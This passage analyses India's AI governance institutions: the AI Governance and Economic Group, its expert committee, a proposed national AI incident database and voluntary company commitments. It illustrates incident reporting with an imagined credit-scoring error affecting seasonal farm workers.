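The 2025 Guidelines keep the Coordination Committee but rename it the AI Governance Group. The Principal Scientific Adviser would head it, and its members would be government agencies, regulators and advisory bodies, according to a newspaper report on the digital newsstand Magzter. MeitY would be the lead ministry, while other ministries and regulators would remain responsible for AI in their own fields. The Guidelines list setting up the group as a short-term priority.

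MeitY described two supporting bodies in place of a single Technical Secretariat. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would join the AI Governance Group in providing strategic oversight, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out technical validation and safety research. This change moved outside experts from the main group to a committee that advises it.

Separating advice from testing has an advantage, because testing models takes different skills and more time than briefing ministers. But the separation also makes it less clear who should maintain the map of the AI ecosystem that the subcommittee's plan relied on.

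### The bodies that MeitY set up in April 2026

MeitY created the main group five months later, with a longer name and a different chair. Its memorandum of 13 April 2026, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), lists ten members. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Minister for Electronics and IT, chairs the group, and Jitin Prasada is vice chair. The other members are:

- the Principal Scientific Adviser
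- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog
- the secretaries of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the secretary of MeitY, who convenes the group

The government announced the group on 16 April, as Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported.

| | Coordination Committee (draft report) | AI Governance Group (2025 Guidelines) | AI Governance and Economic Group (April 2026) |
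|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Possibly the Principal Scientific Adviser | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Regulators | Members | Members | No seats |
| Outside experts | Members | On a separate committee | On a separate committee |
| Main work | Joint guidance, risk assessment, datasets | Coordinating AI governance | Coordination, plus planning for AI's deployment and its effect on jobs |
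| Legal footing | Not statutory | A recommendation | Ministry memorandum that cites no statute |

The most important change is the absence of regulators. Nadkarni's opinion piece for the IAPP, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, noted that the group leaves out the Reserve Bank, the securities and telecom regulators, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. Yet the group's first task is to coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators". IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* presents this as a balance in which the group sets the direction and regulators keep their own roles.

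A group of ten can work faster than one that includes every regulator, and some members can represent related fields, as the telecommunications secretary can for telecom. But a department does not have all the information its regulator has. In the insurance example, neither the insurance regulator nor the Reserve Bank would now be a member, so they would compare their complaints only if invited. The group can invite regulators or consult them informally, but its memorandum does not require it to.

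The new chair, a cabinet minister, can get other ministries to act more easily than a scientific adviser could. However, three of the ten members, including the chair and the convener, now come from MeitY, which makes the earlier worry about independence more pressing. MeitY could make these changes easily because the group has no statutory basis and the memorandum needed only the minister's approval.

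The group's nine tasks go beyond those in the draft report. They include studying risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments, and issuing guidelines to hold companies accountable for complying with Indian law. The group must also assess how AI will affect jobs, plan for workers' transitions and draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces these employment tasks to the Economic Survey, the government's annual review of the economy, which had called for an authority to align the use of AI with labour-market conditions.

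The group must also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the availability of data, skills and legal frameworks, and on workers' capacity to adjust. For example, a system for reading chest X-rays might have enough data but too few trained staff, which would suggest a pilot. Unlike the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, these categories measure how ready India is for a use of AI and do not directly measure how much harm it could do.

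### The expert committee

A second memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), set up the advisory body. The secretary of MeitY chairs it. The other members are Ravindran, IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, and representatives of three industry associations: NASSCOM, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. The memorandum still uses the older name "AI Governance Group" for the parent body.

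The expert committee briefs the main group on AI policy, new capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps and developments abroad, and contributes to India's diplomacy on AI. FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India’s AI Governance Architecture* (2026) calls it a standing body that turns technical and policy issues into "actionable insights" for the group.

The expert committee is a poor substitute for the Technical Secretariat. The subcommittee had proposed an office with staff to map the ecosystem and develop metrics. MeitY gave neither task to the expert committee, and it did not assign them to the AI Safety Institute in either memorandum.

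MeitY also did not adopt the safeguards that the Centre for Internet & Society had proposed for the secretariat. Industry associations hold three of the expert committee's six seats, and civil society holds none. The memorandum does not require members to disclose their affiliations, although the associations' names make their interests clear. The committee only advises, so its members cannot decide anything in their own favour, but they can influence which risks ministers hear about.

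### Activity up to December 2026

It is unclear whether the AI Governance and Economic Group had met by early December 2026, and no decision by the group is known. Most of the available information is about what officials expected it to do. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported in late April that the group would probably push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI services in India. Officials also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

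On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI safety within a month, saying "I will request the department" to produce it (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). His remark did not mention the group he chairs, although one of its tasks is to study the need for legal changes. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, when MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

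Meanwhile, the telecom regulator was preparing rules for its own sector. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) describes a draft of 30 October that would require operators to set up internal AI committees and would hold the operators responsible when their AI systems fail. The regulator may have consulted members of the group, and the 2025 Guidelines leave such rules to sector regulators anyway. But if the Reserve Bank or the insurance regulator writes different rules for the same kinds of model, companies that serve several sectors will face the fragmentation that the subcommittee wanted the Coordination Committee to prevent.

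## The incident database and the voluntary commitments

The subcommittee wanted regulation to respond to "real and specific" harm, which requires a record of the harm AI is causing. It therefore recommended that the proposed Technical Secretariat run a national database of AI incidents. It also recommended that the secretariat persuade companies to make voluntary commitments, chiefly about transparency. Neither proposal would have placed a new legal duty on private companies.

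### What counts as an AI incident

The subcommittee's definition of an AI incident includes cyber incidents but is much broader. According to Hindustan Times, an AI incident could also be a malfunction, a discriminatory or unauthorised result, unexpected behaviour, a privacy violation or a threat to physical safety. The CERT-In rules, as Rautray summarised them, define a cyber incident mainly by damage to security, such as unauthorised access or a loss of confidentiality. If a bank's software turns down good borrowers, that could be an AI incident even though nobody has broken into anything.

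Rautray objected that the subcommittee had not explained why existing data breach laws were inadequate. This is a fair point about privacy violations, which a company might have to report twice. It does not apply to discriminatory results, because software can discriminate without a data breach.

The Centre for Internet & Society asked for a clearer definition of AI risk, since the risk depends on who is affected. A company may lose clients because of an AI system, and a person may lose health insurance because of a biased one. The quoted definition also sets no minimum severity, so a chatbot that gives the wrong train time could count alongside software that leads to a wrongful arrest.

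### How reports would reach regulators

Hindustan Times reported that at first only public sector organisations would have to report incidents, while the subcommittee encouraged private companies to report voluntarily. The Technical Secretariat would collect the reports, look for patterns and brief the Coordination Committee, whose members could act under their own laws. NITI Aayog had recommended a similar database in 2021.

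The subcommittee wanted reporting rules that protected confidentiality and focused on reducing harm, "not fault finding". USISPF told its members that the database would encourage reporting without penalising those who report. But the secretariat could not have promised immunity without statutory powers. A regulator that learned of the incident could still investigate it and impose a fine, so a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against reporting voluntarily.

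### A credit-scoring error, as an illustration

An imaginary state-owned bank buys a credit-scoring model from a private vendor. The model treats irregular deposits as a sign that a borrower will default. Seasonal farm workers earn most of their income in a few months of the year, so the model rejects many who have always repaid their loans.

The error is hard to notice. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. The vendor may see the scores from all its clients but cannot check whether the refusals were correct, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. Branch staff are the most likely to suspect a problem, when the model rejects customers they know to be reliable.

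An auditor could test their suspicion by looking only at applicants who had repaid earlier loans from a village cooperative. Suppose the model refuses 10% of the salaried applicants in this group but 800 of the 2,000 seasonal workers, or 40%. At the salaried rate it would have refused 200 seasonal workers, so about 600 refusals need explaining.

As a public body, the bank would have to report the error. The vendor would not, and neither would a private lender using the same model. To be useful, the bank's record would need at least the following:

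| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Vendor, model and version | To find other lenders with the same fault |
| Dates and number of people affected | To judge how serious the error is |
| Refusal rates for comparable applicants | To show that the model treated similar people differently |
| Suspected cause, here irregular deposits | To tell other lenders what to test |
| Correction, and any review of past refusals | To show whether the harm has stopped |

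The information could get lost at several points. The branch might file the problem as an ordinary customer complaint. The bank might not know how the model works, or its contract might forbid sharing the vendor's test results. If the private lender stays silent, the secretariat sees a problem at one bank rather than a fault in the product. If both lenders report but one writes "bias" and the other "data error", the staff may not connect the two reports.

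Even a complete record would not get anyone a loan, because the bank would still have to reconsider the applications, and only the Reserve Bank or a court could force it to.

### Objections to the database

IT for Change wanted India to require the reporting of serious incidents, on the model of Article 73 of the EU's AI Act. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that this article requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, says draft EU guidance counts discriminatory loan approvals as reportable. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so there is little experience yet of how well the rule works.

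In the credit-scoring example, the EU approach would put the duty on the vendor, which knows the model and supplies several lenders. The subcommittee put it on the bank, and only because the bank is state-owned. The Centre for Internet & Society also saw this as a weakness, because public bodies usually buy AI systems rather than build them and may not understand them well enough to recognise a fault.

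There is some evidence that voluntary reporting works poorly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that in healthcare it had led to incidents going unreported and data that analysts could not compare. Compulsory reporting would capture more incidents, but only those that someone had noticed. A common format would do more than compulsory reporting to make the data comparable.

The Centre also objected that a database records harm only after it has happened, whereas a risk assessment is done before anyone uses the system. A database can prevent the same harm from happening again, which was the subcommittee's purpose. But it would not have helped the first 600 farm workers, while a test on seasonal incomes before launch might have. The Centre suggested that the secretariat start by listing the risks that researchers, civil society and international organisations had already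 identified.

Access Now wanted the public to know about the database and be able to scrutinise it, and wanted periodic reviews to improve it. The Centre wanted researchers and civil society groups to have access, as they do to the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both requests partly conflict with the confidentiality the subcommittee promised. One compromise would be to name the product and describe the fault but withhold the name of the reporting organisation.

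The Internet Governance Project advises using existing international databases, which would save money, but those databases are not easy to combine. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that they differ in structure and detail, and that some offer only high-level descriptions. The databases would also miss the credit-scoring error unless someone had already made it public.

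### The chairman's own proposal

Ravindran, who chaired the subcommittee, later proposed a stricter system. In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a discussion paper from his research centre, Raju and Ravindran (2025) recommended that an independent ombudsman run the database. They reasoned that India has no enforcement agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In.

Developers and deployers of high-risk public systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Citizens could also submit reports. Software would add Indian cases from news articles, legal documents and the international databases, which partly matches the Internet Governance Project's suggestion. The ombudsman would set deadlines for reporting, checking and publishing incidents, and keep a register of AI systems used by government.

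The paper answers several objections to the draft report. The ombudsman would be independent, private companies would have to report, and the register would show which public bodies use AI before anything goes wrong. But Raju and Ravindran also wanted sector regulators to identify who is liable after an incident, and to be able to fine those responsible or shut the system down. Companies might then report as little as they could. The paper also proposes a reporting form, which has no official status.

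### What companies would promise

The commitments could vary between sectors. Hindustan Times and Access Now between them mention six:

- disclosing what a system is for
- publishing regular transparency reports, from both developers and deployers
- testing and monitoring the quality of data
- assessing security and vulnerabilities
- red-teaming, in which testers inside or outside the company try to make a system fail
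- allowing qualified outsiders to review systems

The subcommittee also wanted "baseline commitments" for highly capable or widely deployed systems. A fault in such a system can affect many users at once and the products other companies build on it.

The Centre for Internet & Society praised the subcommittee for extending transparency to the government, including law enforcement, and wanted audits added to the list. In its survey on AI in healthcare, 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. This suggests that many organisations could manage an audit. However, the answers were self-reported, and checking how a hospital stores its records is easier than checking whether a diagnostic model works equally well for all patients.

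Access Now asked MeitY to make the commitments compulsory for government bodies. It also wanted industry groups to consult widely before drafting them, and companies to give security researchers a way to report flaws. The case for compulsion is especially strong for government bodies, because people cannot switch to another provider when a welfare office uses a faulty system.

### Regulating companies or regulating uses

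The subcommittee considered two kinds of regulation that could go further than voluntary commitments. Under entity-based regulation, an authority licenses or authorises particular companies, as India already does with banks. Under activity-based regulation, the rules depend on what people use a system for. For example, a rule that every lender must explain why it refused a loan would apply to both banks and lending apps.

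According to Tech Policy Press, the subcommittee also considered combining the two, but concluded that it was better to start with activity-based regulation because it was more suited to reducing harm. This follows from its view that risk depends partly on where people deploy a system. The same language model is much more likely to cause harm when it advises patients on drug doses than when it drafts birthday messages. Licensing the developer would burden both uses equally and favour large companies, which can more easily afford to apply.

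Activity-based regulation works less well when a fault begins further up the supply chain. In the credit-scoring example, lending rules would apply to the bank but not to the vendor, which does not lend money. The baseline commitments would partly fill this gap because they are based on how capable or widely used a system is, but only if the vendor chose to make them.

### Voluntary promises or binding duties

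Civil society groups doubted that voluntary commitments would achieve much. Sridhar, in Tech Policy Press, argued that they create no effective obligations towards citizens and depend on the goodwill of technology companies. She expected companies to do the bare minimum and withhold much of their information. She also objected that self-regulation takes decisions about AI out of democratic politics. The Internet Freedom Foundation and IT for Change likewise wanted enforceable duties.

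The Internet Governance Project agreed that a general promise about "AI" would not work, and said that voluntary measures are only as effective as the industry's intention and ability to comply. But it drew a different conclusion, preferring contracts, which AI companies already use to license training data, and sector rules for dangerous uses. These rules would depend on how much damage a product could do, not on whether it was called AI. A diagnostic system, for example, might face the same kind of review as a prescription drug.

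Contracts work reasonably well between companies that can negotiate. The bank could require the vendor to test its model and pay for errors. But the farm workers have no contract with the vendor, and the bank may not complain on their behalf if wrongful refusals cost it little. Sector rules would protect the workers better if the Reserve Bank wrote them.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, supported a risk-based framework but warned that broad commitments create uncertainty when responsibilities are undefined. Industry and civil society were closer on this point than they might appear. A company that builds a model and a bank that uses it need to know which of them is responsible for testing it for bias, whether the testing is voluntary or mandatory.

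The best argument for starting with voluntary commitments is that the government did not yet know which duties would be useful. Amlan Mohanty, who later joined the committee that drafted the 2025 Guidelines, made this argument in a paper on self-regulation for CeRAI. One benefit he listed was evidence about market behaviour, risks and regulatory gaps, which policymakers could use to design later rules. That works only if companies publish comparable information, and they have little reason to do so when it makes them look worse than their competitors. Requiring companies to disclose this information, while imposing few other duties, would have produced the evidence more reliably.

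### Both proposals in the 2025 Guidelines

The drafting committee kept the database but changed its design. MeitY's 2025 Guidelines describe a central system that can query smaller databases kept by sector regulators or other authorised bodies, instead of a single collection run by the Technical Secretariat. All the databases would use the same format. In the credit-scoring example, the bank might report to a Reserve Bank database, and the central system could then search for similar cases in insurance. The Reserve Bank's own committee had already proposed tiered reporting of AI failures in finance, including bias. The Guidelines do not assign the central database to a specific body.

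Individuals as well as organisations could now report incidents. Reporting would be confidential and free from "the threat of penalties", and the findings would help policymakers identify new risks and strengthen oversight. The Guidelines encourage reporting but do not require it of anyone. They omit the duty on public bodies that Hindustan Times had described, so on this point the final text is weaker than the draft.

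The Guidelines define an AI incident inconsistently, which could cause difficulty. They quote the OECD's definition, under which a system must have led to harm, but their glossary also includes events that could cause harm. If the bank's auditor had caught the fault before the model refused anyone, it would be an incident only under the glossary's definition. Near misses like this are worth recording because they reveal faults before anyone is harmed.

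The committee also wanted companies' complaint systems to be separate from the database. The two serve different purposes, since people complain to get a remedy, not to help researchers find patterns. But complaints from rejected borrowers may be the first sign of a faulty lending model, and they would reach the database only if someone passed them on.

The committee relied on incentives to encourage voluntary commitments. Companies that adopt safeguards voluntarily might receive technical help, government endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under relaxed rules. Low-risk systems might need only transparency reports and a complaints procedure, while those in health or finance might need more. Companies could share sensitive reports with regulators in confidence. The committee still preferred to regulate uses of AI, and told regulators to avoid licences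 and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary.

In The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, the Internet Freedom Foundation welcomed the new institutions but criticised the lack of binding duties for high-risk systems, especially those the state uses in welfare and policing. The Guidelines do not require a public register of government algorithms or give people a right to a human alternative for essential services. The foundation pointed out that failed biometric checks can already cut people off from food rations. This criticism is well founded, because the usual argument that voluntary measures protect young companies from heavy costs is weak when the user is a government department.

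The Guidelines leave room for making the measures mandatory. They state that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance with these measures" within 9–12 months. The foundation took this to mean a trial period, after which MeitY would consider making some measures mandatory. The wording could also mean only that MeitY would publish a timetable. The twelve months ended on 5 November 2026, and it is unclear whether MeitY published a schedule. By then Vaishnaw had said AI's risks justified a law, so binding duties may come through legislation instead.

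### Progress on the database by December 2026

The most detailed official work has come from the telecom sector. In June 2025, *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described a draft standard for recording and classifying AI failures from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. The standard was part of a plan for companies, developers and public institutions to report incidents in critical infrastructure, which includes telecoms, power and energy, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. In November, the 2025 Guidelines still described the standard as a draft.

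A year after Grover's article, India was still working on a related international format, for incident databases covering broadband cable networks. The Department of Telecommunications submitted its *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) to the International Telecommunication Union in June. Such a format could help engineers compare network failures, but a record of wrongful loan refusals needs different information, such as the groups affected.

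In January 2026, the Principal Scientific Adviser's white paper on the techno-legal framework described the national database as something the government would create, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). There was still no public sign of a working database or an official national reporting form in early December. MeitY has not clearly missed a deadline, because the Guidelines placed the groundwork in the "short term" and the launch in the "medium term" without giving dates for either.
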